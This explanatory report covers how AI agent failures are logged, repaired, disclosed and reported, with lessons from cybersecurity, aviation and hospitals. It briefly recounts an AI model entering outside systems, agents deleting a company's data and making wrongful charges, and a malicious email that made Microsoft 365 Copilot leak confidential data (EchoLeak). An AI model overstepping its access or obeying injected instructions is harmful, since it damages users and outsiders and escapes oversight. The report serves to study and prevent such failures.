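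People may agree that something failed but disagree about whether to count it as an AI incident. In March 2026, Amazon's shopping website had several serious outages in one week, including a six-hour outage that stopped customers from checking out, seeing prices or using their accounts. *Governing AI Agents*, a commentary from the Wharton business school, reports that internal documents linked a "trend of incidents" to "Gen-AI assisted changes", meaning software changes that engineers had made with AI tools.

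Amazon's public account was narrower. The company said that only one incident had directly involved AI tools, and that it happened because an engineer followed inaccurate advice an AI agent had drawn from an outdated internal wiki, not because of AI-written code. Amazon then required senior engineers to do more reviews of changes made with AI.

Both accounts may be accurate, because they may cover different things. "Gen-AI assisted" covers any change in which an engineer used an AI tool, even if the tool's contribution was correct. Amazon counted only incidents in which AI was directly involved. The OECD defines an AI incident as an event in which an AI system "directly or indirectly" leads to certain harms, including harm to property. The agent's bad advice could meet that definition even though a person acted on it. Under Ezell and colleagues' framework, the outdated wiki was a contextual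 factor and the agent's reliance on it was a cognitive error. Blaming only the engineer would therefore mean missing two possible fixes.

A trend in the internal documents would not prove that AI made outages more likely either. Suppose engineers made 1,000 changes, 800 of them with AI, and five changes caused outages, four of them made with AI. Most of the outages would involve AI, but the failure rate would be 0.5% both with and without it. To determine whether AI made outages more likely, an investigator would need the records for every outage, the advice or code that the AI tool supplied, and the number of AI-assisted changes that caused no outage.

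Amazon sells AI tools, so it had an interest in the narrower account. The staff who wrote the internal documents may have had less reason to protect the company's image, but they perhaps wrote them before anyone had finished investigating. Companies could avoid some of these disputes by stating what the AI did, what a person did and which definition they are using, instead of only saying whether AI was "the cause".

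### Flaws that outsiders report

Outside researchers sometimes find a weakness before it harms anyone. They usually tell the company privately, give it time to fix the problem and then publish the details. In 2025, researchers at Aim Labs found that a malicious email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. They reported the flaw, which they called EchoLeak, and Microsoft fixed it.

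Outside reporting clearly succeeded here, but according to Ezell and colleagues, the published notices describe what happened without explaining why the assistant complied. Without the logs, the assistant's reasoning and a record of the repair, outsiders can't tell whether a differently worded email would still work.

Reporting a flaw in an agent is harder than reporting one in ordinary software, because the same input can produce different results. Suppose a malicious email fools an agent one time in five. If the vendor tries it once, the attack has an 80% chance of failing, and the vendor may dismiss the report. Ten independent attempts would reveal the flaw about 89% of the time. A good report therefore gives the exact version and settings, the full input, and how many attempts succeeded. Researchers may need to contact both the product vendor and the model developer, since either might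 be able to fix the problem.

Outsiders can also discover incidents that a company has not disclosed. The Next Web credits outside researchers with finding the agents on the German wiki, and cites Reuters as reporting that OpenAI's leaders had known about the agents' activity for weeks before the company said anything publicly. OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September and promised a framework for disclosing such events. The case shows why a reporting system should not rely entirely on the company whose agent failed.

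The three state laws let members of the public report critical safety incidents, though few outsiders will see anything that meets the definition. When a frontier developer releases a new model, the laws also require it to publish a way for people to contact it. The stranger with the mistaken charge could use that contact, but the laws do not require anyone to answer her. The AI Office has separate confidential tools for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build on other firms' models, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

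A report can still go unhandled if it isn't clear which of two systems covers it. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which compares nine safety-critical industries, covers harm to safety and rights but excludes security incidents in which outsiders compromise an AI system. The tricked purchase is arguably both a harm of this kind and a security incident. If security teams handle attacks and a different office handles AI failures, somebody needs to pass such cases between them.

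### How much should companies disclose?

Companies have three serious reasons to be cautious about reporting agent failures. One is confidentiality, which protects privacy and security. How much a company can share depends on the reader. A regulator can keep a log confidential, whereas a newspaper would publish it, and someone whose password was stolen needs to know only that an agent took it. Companies can therefore justify giving some readers less detail, but rarely leaving affected people uninformed.

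Liability is harder to deal with. A company that writes "our filter failed" gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue it, and Ezell and colleagues observe that legal uncertainty can discourage full reporting. One solution would be to bar claimants from using the report in court but let them obtain the underlying logs. Companies could then write frankly, and an injured outsider could still prove her case. Protecting the logs as well would go too far, because she might have no other evidence.

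Too many trivial reports could also bury the important ones. If a vendor's agents made 100 million runs a day and 10 in a million failed, the vendor would have 365,000 failures a year to report. Agence Europe, a news service, reports that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff work on AI safety. If each of them read ten reports a day for 220 working days a year and did nothing else, they would read 88,000, less than a quarter of that one vendor's reports.

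The high thresholds in the state laws avoid this problem, but they also exclude nearly all failures. It would be better to require individual reports for serious harm and for near misses that could have caused it, and regular totals for ordinary failures. The EU code already allows companies to group similar incidents if they meet the deadline for the earliest one, so a single report could cover forty identical malicious emails.

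Companies would need to report how many runs they monitored along with their failure totals, because a company that monitors its agents well will find more failures and may look worse than one that barely checks. Customers can compare a vendor's rate of 300 failures in 30 million monitored runs with other vendors' rates. But if another vendor reports three failures without saying how many runs it checked, customers can't tell whether its agents are safer.

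## Do logs, recovery help and incident reports reduce harm in other industries?

Other industries have used logs, recovery help and incident reports for much longer than AI companies, so researchers have had time to measure some of their effects. The results are mixed, and some of the best-known systems have the weakest evidence that they reduce harm.

### Logs and the Microsoft email intrusion

In May and June 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government read email that Microsoft hosted for its customers. They had obtained a signing key, which Microsoft's systems use to confirm that a user has logged in, and a flaw in those systems let them use it to open almost any account. In its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel of officials and private experts, counted 22 organisations and more than 500 people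 among the victims. The hackers downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

The State Department, not Microsoft, noticed the intrusion. Its security staff had written an alarm that flagged unusual access to mailboxes, using a detailed log that Microsoft supplied only to customers with a more expensive licence. The alarm had been wrong before, and the activity it flagged on 16 June could have been normal, but staff investigated and contacted Microsoft that day.

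The Commerce Department did not have the expensive licence. The table compares the two departments, using dates from the Board's report.

| | State Department | Commerce Department |
|---|---|---|
| Had the detailed log | Yes | No |
| First known access by the hackers | 13 June | 6 June |
| How it found out | Its own alarm, on 16 June | Notice from Microsoft, on 23 June |
| Time to find out | 3 days | 17 days |

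This comparison favours logs, but it involves only two organisations, and they differed in other ways. The State Department had three years' experience of writing such alarms. State's start date is also uncertain, because it comes from what the department told the FBI that week. Commerce's start date changed from 21 June to 6 June after Microsoft supplied more records, and State's might have changed too.

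In another way, the table understates the value of the log. Microsoft notified Commerce on 23 June only because State had reported the intrusion a week earlier. The hackers had been in some mailboxes for at least six weeks, and without State's log they might have stayed much longer.

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, re-created the hackers' method of copying email and concluded that the hackers could not have avoided leaving entries in the log, so other victims could in principle have detected the intruders. But the Board heard that few organisations studied this log closely, and that small ones would find it difficult to do so.

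Victims could not obtain the log afterwards either. Microsoft switched on detailed logging for the Commerce Department after the intrusion was discovered, but it had never collected the earlier data, so the department could not fully assess what it had lost. British victims had the same problem. Microsoft's own records were also incomplete, and it could not establish how the hackers had stolen the key.

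In July 2023, Microsoft announced that it would give customers on its standard licence the mailbox log and other detailed logs at no extra cost, and keep their logs for 180 days instead of 90. The Board later recommended that all cloud companies provide security logs for free and store them for at least six months. No published study appears to have measured whether Microsoft's customers now detect intrusions sooner.

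The case for free logs applies to AI agents too. A shop that discovers hundreds of wrong refunds needs to know what its agent did last month, and the vendor can't tell the shop if it started recording only after the complaint. Vendors could reasonably charge for software that analyses logs, but they should keep basic logs at no extra charge for every customer whose agent can do serious damage.

### How long do intrusions last?

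Mandiant, a Google-owned company that investigates cyberattacks, publishes broader data on "dwell time", the number of days an intruder is inside a system before anyone detects it. The table's 2025 figures come from Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), and its 2024 figures come from Google Cloud's summary of the previous edition.

| Who raised the alarm | Share of cases in 2025 | Median dwell time in 2024 | Median dwell time in 2025 |
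|---|---|---|---|
| The organisation itself | 52% | 10 days | 9 days |
| An outside body, such as the police | 34% | 26 days | 25 to 26 days |
| The attacker, usually in a ransom note | 14% | 5 days | 7 days |
| All cases | 100% | 11 days | 14 days |

Organisations that found the intruder themselves did so in about a third of the time that outside bodies took. Organisations probably catch the clumsy intruders themselves and miss the stealthy ones, which outsiders later discover. If so, the gap would appear even if extra monitoring achieved nothing, so it doesn't show that better internal monitoring cuts the time intruders go undetected by two-thirds. A fair test would compare similar intrusions at organisations with and without a given kind of monitoring.

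The long-term trend is more encouraging. Between 2011 and 2025, the median detection time for all cases fell from 416 days to 14, while the share of intrusions that organisations found themselves rose from 6% to 52%. Better monitoring probably contributed, but ransomware may explain some of the fall in detection time, because attackers who want a ransom have to announce themselves. The figures also cover only cases Mandiant investigated, which may not be typical.

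The longest intrusions show why companies need to keep logs for a long time. Mandiant's announcement of *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) says the median espionage intrusion lasted 122 days. Intruders who used the stealthy program Brickstorm stayed for nearly 400 days, so an organisation that kept logs for the usual 90 days could not see how they had got in. AI companies face the same problem. Anthropic took seven months to notice that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had entered outside systems.

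These numbers are a poor guide to how quickly a company will notice a failing agent, because intruders try to hide and a mistaken agent does not. However, an agent's mistakes, such as wrong refunds, can still look like ordinary work.

### Recovery help after the CrowdStrike outage

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs on its customers' computers. On 19 July 2024 it sent out a faulty update that crashed Windows computers. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* estimated that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. CBS News' *CrowdStrike says more than 97% of Windows sensors are back online* reported that the insurance services company Parametrix put the losses of Fortune 500 companies, the largest in the US, at more than $5 billion.

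CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, which protected computers that had not yet received it but did not fix those that had already crashed. The table, based on CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) and reports by SecurityWeek and The Record, shows the help that followed. A "sensor" is the CrowdStrike program on each computer.

| Date | Help available | Published progress |
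|---|---|---|
| 19 July | Manual repair | Some systems back within hours |
| 20 July | Microsoft releases a repair tool that runs from a USB drive | No percentage |
| 21 July | CrowdStrike tests a faster technique with customers | "Many" devices back |
| 22 July | CrowdStrike introduces automated repair | No percentage |
| 24 July | Automated repair continues | Over 97% of Windows sensors online |
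| 29 July | Automated repair continues | About 99% of Windows sensors online |

The 78 minutes before the withdrawal were less than 1% of the time it took to reach 97%. Nearly all of the outage was recovery time, as it was for PocketOS and Grigorev's course platform.

The first tools still required a lot of work from customers. CrowdStrike's *Using the Microsoft Recovery Tool for Automated Host Remediation* (2024) explains that staff needed administrator rights to prepare the USB drive, and a recovery key for each computer with an encrypted disk. If a company stored its keys on a server that had also crashed, it would have had to repair that server first. Microsoft's *KB5042429* (2024) describes how to run the repair over the local network for computers that could not start from a USB drive.

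These tools seem very likely to have helped, since customers had no other quick way to repair thousands of computers. But the published figures can't show how much. The first percentage dates from two days after automated repair began, so there is no earlier rate to compare it with. There is also no group of similar customers who went without the tools.

The percentages also make the recovery look more complete than it was, because they count all Windows sensors, including those on computers that never crashed. If CrowdStrike had sensors on 20 million Windows computers (an invented number) and 3% were still offline, that would be 600,000 computers, or 7% of the 8.5 million that crashed. Some computers are offline in any normal week, and CrowdStrike says the number of connected sensors typically varies by about 1%.

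For agents, the closest equivalent to the CrowdStrike outage is a faulty model update. The vendor could switch every shop back to the old model within minutes, but the wrong refunds and damaged records would remain. It could prepare by building a tool that lists every action the faulty version took and reverses those that can be reversed. CrowdStrike took three days to introduce automated repair, even though every crashed computer had the same bad file. An agent's damage would differ from shop to shop, so a tool written after the failure would probably take longer.

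CrowdStrike has since started sending such updates to one group of customers at a time, and lets customers control how they receive them. Sending updates in stages also makes recovery easier, because support staff can give each affected customer much more help when there are 1,000 of them than when there are 100,000.

### Do breach notices protect the people who receive them?

The best statistical evidence on whether notification reduces harm comes from US state laws that require companies to tell people when their personal data has been lost or stolen. States adopted these laws in different years, so researchers can compare changes in states that had just passed one with changes in states that had not.

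*Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) estimated the effect of laws that require organizations to disclose data breaches. It used complaints made from 2002 to 2009 to the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection agency, and found that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average. An earlier version of the study, with fewer years of data, found a reduction of just under 2%.

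A fall of 6% is useful but modest, and there is some doubt about it because most victims of identity theft never complain to the Commission. A notice may also prompt people to check their accounts, discover a theft and report it. Complaints could then rise while thefts fall, which would make the laws look less effective than they are.

Later studies disagree about whether the laws work.

| Study | Method | Result |
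|---|---|---|
| Bisogni and Asghari (2020), *More Than a Suspect* | Breaches and identity thefts in US states, 2005 to 2017 | The laws slightly reduced identity theft |
| Greenwood and Vaaler, *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* | Comparison of states before and after they passed laws | No fall in the number or size of breaches, or in later misuse of data |
| Kesari, *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* | Comparison of each state with a weighted mix of similar states | Small effects from basic notice, but about 10% fewer identity theft reports where companies also had to tell a state regulator |

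Kesari's result suggests that the details of a law matter more than whether a state has one. A regulator can ask questions a customer would not think of and compare one company's breaches with another's. Kesari also found that laws with no exemption for low-risk breaches increased identity theft reports by about 4%. This may be because people who receive many trivial notices stop reading them, or the notices may simply have led more people to report identity theft.

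Notices also fail when people don't believe them. During the 2023 email intrusion, some victims told the FBI that they had thought Microsoft's warnings were spam. Congressman Don Bacon suspected that an email asking him to change his password was fraudulent. He changed it anyway, without using the link, and learned from the FBI a month later that hackers had been in his account. The FBI then decided to notify every account owner it had identified. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommended a distinctive phone alert, like the alerts for missing children. It also said that companies should check that victims of the most serious incidents have received the warning.

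These studies apply most directly when an agent leaks personal data, because that is a data breach. Notifying people should help more when they can end the danger themselves, for example by changing a stolen password. Someone who has never dealt with an AI vendor will probably suspect a scam if it emails her to say that an AI agent has used her card. The vendor should therefore ask her bank to pass on the message, or name a page on its own website where she can confirm it.

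### Confidential reports in aviation

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Dulles airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the approach in the same way and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning TWA's.

The US created the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976, partly in response. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others can report mistakes and near misses to it in confidence. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation, pays for the system, but the space agency NASA runs it, because pilots were reluctant to confess to the body that could take away their licences. Someone who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, but not for accidents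 or crimes. NASA's analysts read the reports, remove the names and send warnings to people who can fix the problem.

The system has received more than two million reports, which shows that people will report their own mistakes if they feel safe doing so, but not that the reports prevented accidents. Fatal airline accidents in the US became much rarer over the same decades, but airlines also adopted collision warnings, terrain warnings, more reliable engines and better simulators. Nobody has convincingly measured how much of the decline was due to the reports. NASA cautions that voluntary reports can't be used to measure how often a problem occurs.

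The number of reports is a bad measure of safety. In 2001, Denmark introduced confidential reporting for air traffic controllers, with protection from punishment. In *The Creation of an Aviation Safety Reporting Culture in Danish Air Traffic Control*, Nørbjerg writes that controllers filed 980 reports in the first year, up from 15 the year before. The increase came from the change in reporting rather than a 65-fold rise in danger. An AI company that makes reporting easier should expect a similar jump.

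There is some evidence that airlines learn only from certain kinds of near misses. *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) studied US airlines from 1990 to 2007 and tested whether accident rates fell after earlier events. Airlines improved after accidents, including those of other airlines, and after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near misses without any clear sign of danger. The study did not test confidential reporting, and other changes at the airlines could explain some of the pattern.

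This finding is a warning for AI companies, because many agent near misses look harmless. The false tip to the Philadelphia police went to a spam folder, so a reviewer could easily classify it as a minor error. Reviewers should ask what would have happened if the spam filter had let the tip through.

### Incident reports in hospitals

Hospitals copied aviation's approach on a large scale, with disappointing results. England's National Health Service set up a national reporting system in 2003 that was receiving around two million reports a year by the late 2010s.

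Most incidents still went unreported. *Sensitivity of Routine System for Reporting Patient Safety Incidents in an NHS Hospital* (Sari, Sheldon and colleagues, 2007) compared the medical notes of 1,006 admissions to one English hospital with the reports that staff had filed. Together they showed 324 incidents. Staff had reported 54 of them (17%), and only about 5% of those that harmed a patient. The study covered a single hospital, but US research has also found that staff report only a small share of harmful events.

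*Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* (Howell, Burns and colleagues, 2015) examined almost six million reports and found no correlation between a hospital's death rate and how often its staff reported incidents. Staff reported incidents somewhat more often where they believed that reports were confidential and received feedback on them.

*How Effective Are Incident-Reporting Systems for Improving Patient Safety?* (Stavropoulou, Doherty and Tosey, 2015) reviewed 43 studies and found some evidence that incident reports led hospitals to change their procedures, but little evidence that patients' outcomes improved. Reporting may still improve outcomes in ways that most studies are too small to detect. For example, a hospital that stops using a confusing drug label may prevent a death every few years.

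Macrae (2016) argues in *The Problem with Incident Reporting* that healthcare put too much effort into collecting large numbers of reports and too little into investigating them. This criticism seems fair, because a nurse who fills in a form after every minor fall and never hears back has little reason to describe the next serious mistake carefully.

AI companies can check for unreported failures at lower cost than most industries, because an agent's activity log records each action automatically. Hospitals have to rely on busy staff to notice a mistake and write it down. A vendor could apply Sari and colleagues' method by having people check a random sample of 1,000 refund runs. If they found 20 failures and customers had reported only four of them, the vendor could estimate that about 80% of failures were going unreported.

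### Hospitals that admit mistakes and offer compensation

When a patient is harmed, some US hospitals do more than report it. They investigate, explain what happened and, if the hospital was at fault, apologise and offer money without waiting for a lawsuit. An outsider affected by an AI agent's failure might want a similar response from the vendor.

In 2001, the University of Michigan's health system began one of the best-known programmes for disclosing medical errors. *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues, 2010) compared the years before and after the programme began.

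| Measure | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New claims per 100,000 patient visits | 7.03 | 4.52 | −36% |
| Lawsuits per 100,000 patient visits | 2.13 | 0.75 | −65% |
| Median time to settle a claim | 1.36 years | 0.95 years | −30% |

The main weakness is the lack of a comparison group, and malpractice claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan during part of this period. *The "Seven Pillars" Response to Patient Safety Incidents* (Lambert, Centomani and colleagues, 2016) found that a similar programme at the University of Illinois nearly doubled the number of incident reports and halved the number of claims, but the study has the same limitation.

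A later study in Massachusetts did use comparison hospitals and found smaller benefits. *Effects of a Communication-and-Resolution Program on Hospitals' Malpractice Claims and Costs* (Kachalia, Sands and colleagues, 2018) followed four hospitals that had adopted such a programme. Trends in new claims and legal defence costs improved at some of them, while compensation costs and settlement times did not change significantly. None of the hospitals did worse. This is probably the most reliable of the three results, and it is good evidence against the fear that honesty leads to ruinous lawsuits.

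But all three studies mostly measure what the programmes did for hospitals. Fewer claims could mean that patients received fair treatment sooner, or that they accepted too little compensation because they had no lawyer. Fewer claims also don't show that doctors made fewer mistakes. *Patients' Experiences With Communication-and-Resolution Programs After Medical Injury* (Moore, Bismark and Mello, 2017) reports interviews with 30 patients and relatives, 18 of whom described a positive experience overall. However, hospitals rarely told interviewees what was being done to prevent the same mistake from happening again, though many wanted to know.

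AI vendors may have less to gain financially from a programme like this. Hospitals save money because injured patients often sue, and lawsuits are expensive to defend. The stranger whom the shop's agent wrongly charged $40 would almost certainly not sue, so paying her promptly saves the vendor no legal fees. The financial case is stronger where an agent has broken into another company's systems or deleted its data, because that company can afford lawyers. For small losses, vendors would need another reason to pay, such as a legal duty or a wish to keep public trust.

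### What would have to carry over?

Aviation and healthcare both collect many incident reports, but aviation seems to have learned more from them. Four conditions may help explain the difference, though aviation also has standard equipment and much simpler work, which make its reports easier to compare. The table shows how far each condition holds for AI agents.

| Condition | US aviation | Hospitals in England | AI agents |
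|---|---|---|---|
| Shared vocabulary | Standard categories of event | National categories, which staff apply unevenly | Names for log entries that are still changing, and no agreed categories of failure |
| Protection for those who report | Limited immunity, with names removed | Confidentiality that varies in practice | Protection for some whistleblowers, mostly where risks are severe |
| Independent analyst | NASA for reports, and a separate board for accidents | A national investigation body, independent by law since 2023 | Outside reviewers whom companies invite, such as METR |
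| Power to require repairs | The FAA can order them | Regulators can inspect hospitals and take action | The European Commission, for the models that the AI Act covers |

A shared vocabulary is the easiest of these to create. If one vendor calls a wrong refund a "tool error" and another calls it a "policy deviation", nobody can combine their figures. The companies could adopt common categories without a new law. But the English hospitals had national categories and still learned little, so a shared vocabulary is not enough on its own.

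Protecting people who report mistakes is more complicated in AI than in aviation. NASA's reporting system protects an individual who admits a mistake, and the airline usually has its own reasons to want the problem fixed. An AI agent that makes a mistake has no career to lose, so the people who need protection are the engineer who dismissed an alarm, the contractor who noticed that a test environment was open to the internet, and the customer who gave an agent too much access. AI reporting laws mostly concern the company's own duty to report, so a confidential channel for these people would add something new. The channel should not exempt the company from compensating people it harmed.

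An independent analyst can catch errors that a company would rather leave uncorrected. In September 2023, Microsoft published a probable explanation of how the hackers had stolen its key. It soon concluded that it had no evidence for an important part of it, but did not correct the post until March 2024, after the Cyber Safety Review Board had asked about it repeatedly. Until then, customers who read the post could have believed that Microsoft had found and closed the gap. Such a body can also be fragile. The Department of Homeland Security dismissed the Board's members in January 2025.

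The power to require repairs probably matters most when a repair is expensive for the company and the harm falls on others. NASA can't order anyone to act, but the FAA can, and airlines know this. Kesari found that breach laws worked better when companies had to tell a regulator. That fits this explanation, although his study can't show whether the regulators' powers were the reason.

Repair orders could take effect faster for AI agents than for aircraft, because mechanics have to modify planes one at a time, while a vendor can change a model for all its customers in an afternoon. But a faulty fix could also spread quickly. CrowdStrike's faulty update reached millions of computers in 78 minutes. A regulator that orders an urgent fix should therefore let the vendor test it on a small group of customers first, and require the vendor to suspend the dangerous function for everyone else until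 the fix passes that test.

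## How many companies offer these measures, and what would make more do so?

There is no full count of the vendors that offer monitoring, stop controls, rollback, incident support and reporting. Two academic surveys cover some of these measures, one for agents and the other for the companies that develop the models inside them.

### What vendors document about their agents

The AI Agent Index by Staufer and colleagues describes 30 agents as of the end of 2025. From 95 candidates, the researchers chose general-purpose products that were open to the public, could act with little supervision, and had many users or a prominent developer. They filled in 45 fields for each agent from documentation, websites, demonstrations and papers, but did not test whether any feature worked. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, and only 4 of 30 sent substantive comments.

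| Measure | Agents with public evidence of it, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| A way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| A programme for outsiders to report security flaws | 18 |
| Detailed traces of actions, with visible reasoning | 10 |
| A mode for watching critical actions live | 5 |
| Results of the company's own safety tests | 5 |
| Testing by an outside organisation | 3 |
| Rollback | Not examined |
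| Help for customers after an incident | Not examined |

Measures with low numbers in this table may be more common than they appear. The researchers wrote "None" when they had confirmed that an agent lacked something, and "None found" when they could find no public information. For example, they found no documented way to stop four agents that run on their own: Alibaba MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n. Some of these may have a stop control that the public documents don't mention, so going by documentation alone, the share of agents with one could be anywhere from two-thirds to all.

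The table could also overstate protection, because a documented control may work badly. On some business platforms, customers could only stop every agent at once or withdraw the whole deployment. A shop that had to shut down its stock agent to stop its refund agent might hesitate while wrong refunds continued.

Missing documentation matters more for measures that customers have to use themselves. A vendor's internal monitor can protect customers who don't know about it, but a stop button is of little use if staff can't find it in the instructions during an incident.

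The Index had the most gaps in its safety information. It found nothing public for 56% of the safety fields, compared with 17% of all fields. Business agents, such as those a shop might use for refunds, had more gaps (66%) than chat assistants (44%). Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety fields, while the agents from Moonshot AI and Manus each had information in one.

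### What model developers disclose after release

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 model developers on 100 disclosure criteria. Seven concern monitoring after release, including whether the developer discloses major security incidents and cases of misuse, gives outsiders a clear way to report flaws, and summarises user feedback. The average developer met three of the seven.

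| Share of the seven disclosed | Companies |
|---|---|
| 100% | IBM |
| 86% | Writer |
| 71% | AI21 Labs, OpenAI |
| 57% | Amazon, Anthropic |
| 43% | Google, Mistral |
| 29% | Meta |
| 0% | Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney, xAI |

These scores measure openness about security and misuse, and none of the seven items covers ordinary mistakes such as wrong refunds. They also describe models rather than agents. IBM earned the highest overall score in the index's history, 95 out of 100, yet Staufer and colleagues found no documented way to stop its watsonx agents. A buyer should therefore ask about the particular product rather than rely on the company's reputation for openness.

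Companies disclosed even less about how people use their models. The average score for usage data was 25%, and no company published detailed figures on how much its models were used. Without such figures, outsiders can't calculate a failure rate from the number of incidents.

More recently, Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) reviewed more than 150 documents about 13 organisations. It judged that the leading companies had made "moderate" progress in reporting incidents and policy violations, and the rest "limited" progress. Companies voluntarily reported some security incidents but often overlooked broader harms to users and society. The public still could not tell how common serious incidents were.

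### Why vendors hold back

Buyers find it hard to tell good recovery features from bad ones. Resaro's *Pathways for Operationalising AI Assurance* argues that organisations buying AI have no reliable, independent way of knowing whether it will perform as promised, so good vendors can't prove they are better than weak ones. Resaro sells AI testing, so it stands to gain from this conclusion, but the lack of any public count of rollback features supports it.

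Suppose a well-tested rollback feature costs a vendor $100 a month per customer and saves the average shop $150 a month. Shops should be willing to pay $100 for it. But if a shop believes only half the vendors advertising such a feature have one that works, it expects to save $75 and won't pay $100. The vendor with the good feature then loses sales to cheaper rivals. Economists call this a "market for lemons", after the American term for a bad used car.

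The problem is worse when failures also harm outsiders, because they pay the vendor nothing. If $90 of the $150 in prevented losses would have fallen on outsiders, the feature is worth only $60 to the shop, even if the shop fully trusts the vendor.

Wan and colleagues suggest that companies publish less about risks than about capabilities partly because reporting risks could increase their liability and lead to lawsuits, whereas good capability results help sell the product.

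Finally, a vendor that looks harder for failures finds more of them. *Deviant Machines* (2026), a paper on how to respond when AI systems break rules, reports that OpenAI's monitors covered only 20% of samples in the runs behind two of its disclosed cases. OpenAI has since said that reviewing its agents' logs will take months and that it has been notifying "dozens of third parties". The review helps those third parties, but it also uncovers more bad news for OpenAI.

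Customers who compare vendors by their public incidents may therefore punish the more honest ones. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) analysed 336 public records of agent failures and found that the type of disclosure accounted for much of the apparent pattern in outcomes and agent autonomy. Its creators work for a company that sells agent security products, but this finding gives buyers a reason to distrust simple incident counts, including the registry's own.

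### Why some vendors invest anyway

Large customers give vendors a commercial reason to do better. In Wan and colleagues' results, the four companies that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68 points, compared with about 30 for the seven that sell to both businesses and consumers. The researchers attribute the gap to businesses wanting evidence about the risks they take on when they build on a model. Business customers may encourage openness but don't guarantee it, since Amazon, one of the four, scored only 39. The comparison also covers only 11 companies.

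Trust also affects how many agents a vendor can sell. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes uncertainty about agents' reliability and security as a barrier to adoption. A shop that has seen a vendor restore a deleted database in ten minutes might give the agent more work and pay the vendor more as a result.

Vendors also save money when failures are smaller, because they handle fewer complaints and lose fewer customers. But these savings are largest when the customer suffers the harm and knows who caused it.

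### Has voluntary practice been enough?

The Singapore Consensus concludes that many recent AI incidents were preventable with existing methods, and that better methods will not be enough without stronger incentives and accountability. If so, market incentives were too weak to get developers to use methods they already had. The contributors included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, writing in their individual capacities, so these conclusions come partly from people inside the industry.

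The deletion at PocketOS fits this judgement, since Railway extended its existing 48-hour delay to the route the agent used only after the incident.

There is still a good case for voluntary practice, because it can start immediately and companies know their own systems best. Srikumar and Nguyen point out that firms can concentrate their monitoring on high-risk agents now, without waiting for industry-wide agreement. IBM raised its transparency score from 64 to 95 in a year and Writer raised its score from 56 to 72, although the law did not require them to disclose most of the information the score covers. Anthropic began searching its records within two days of learning about OpenAI's breach.

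When reporting is voluntary, companies can stop doing it. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the share of contacted companies that agreed to prepare a transparency report fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. The average score also fell, from 58 to 41, partly because the test was harder, with 55 new questions out of 100.

Companies seem most likely to adopt measures voluntarily when they benefit from them. Of the 30 agents in Staufer and colleagues' index, 20 support the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting agents to tools that makes them more useful to buyers. Only one, ChatGPT Agent, signs its requests to websites, which mainly helps outsiders. Logs and stop buttons may therefore spread reasonably well voluntarily, but vendors will probably need some outside pressure to adopt measures that mainly help outsiders.

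### Procurement and common standards

Large buyers can apply that pressure through their contracts. A government or bank could refuse to buy an agent unless the vendor provides a tested stop control, keeps logs for six months and notifies any outsiders the agent harms. This needs no new law. Companies that sell to businesses score higher, which is some evidence that demanding customers influence what vendors offer.

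However, a vendor may reserve the best features for its largest customers, as Microsoft once did with its detailed security logs. Big buyers could prevent this by requiring vendors to include basic logs and stop controls in every plan. They should also ask vendors to demonstrate their features, because a vendor can satisfy a contract that only requires a rollback feature by supplying a poor one. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* observes that when vendors disclose little, buyers have to rely more on their own testing and on monitoring after installation. Unlike a bank, the online shop probably can't afford such tests.

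Common standards would let one set of tests serve many buyers. OpenTelemetry's unfinished conventions are a start toward a standard for agents' traces, and Srikumar and Nguyen want any shared format to include privacy protections from the beginning. A standard for recovery could require vendors to state how long restoration takes and which actions they can't undo.

Standards bodies are slow, though. Pratt's *Can Assurance Help Build AI Systems That We Can Trust?*, a Partnership on AI account of an industry summit, reports that formal work on agent guidance at ISO, the international standards body, was still at an early planning stage. Agents may have changed by the time a detailed standard appears. Pratt reports that a partial answer is to standardise how people carry out a test instead of the score every system must reach.

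A certificate can also become common while giving buyers little information. Staufer and colleagues found that only 5 of their 30 agents lacked documented compliance standards, while 10 lacked a published safety framework. But most of the compliance standards concern data security. HubSpot, for example, named the firm that tested its systems by trying to break in, but did not publish the methods or results. A useful standard for agents would require vendors to publish measurements, such as the median time to restore a test database.

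### Liability and protection for early reports

If vendors had to pay for the harm their agents cause, they would have a reason to protect outsiders as well as customers. But this works only if victims make claims. For example, a monitor that costs $100,000 a year might prevent 5,000 mistaken charges of $40 each, or $200,000 of harm. If one victim in a hundred makes a claim, the monitor saves the vendor only $2,000 in compensation. Liability is therefore more promising for large losses, such as a deleted database, unless victims can combine small claims or a regulator can act for them.

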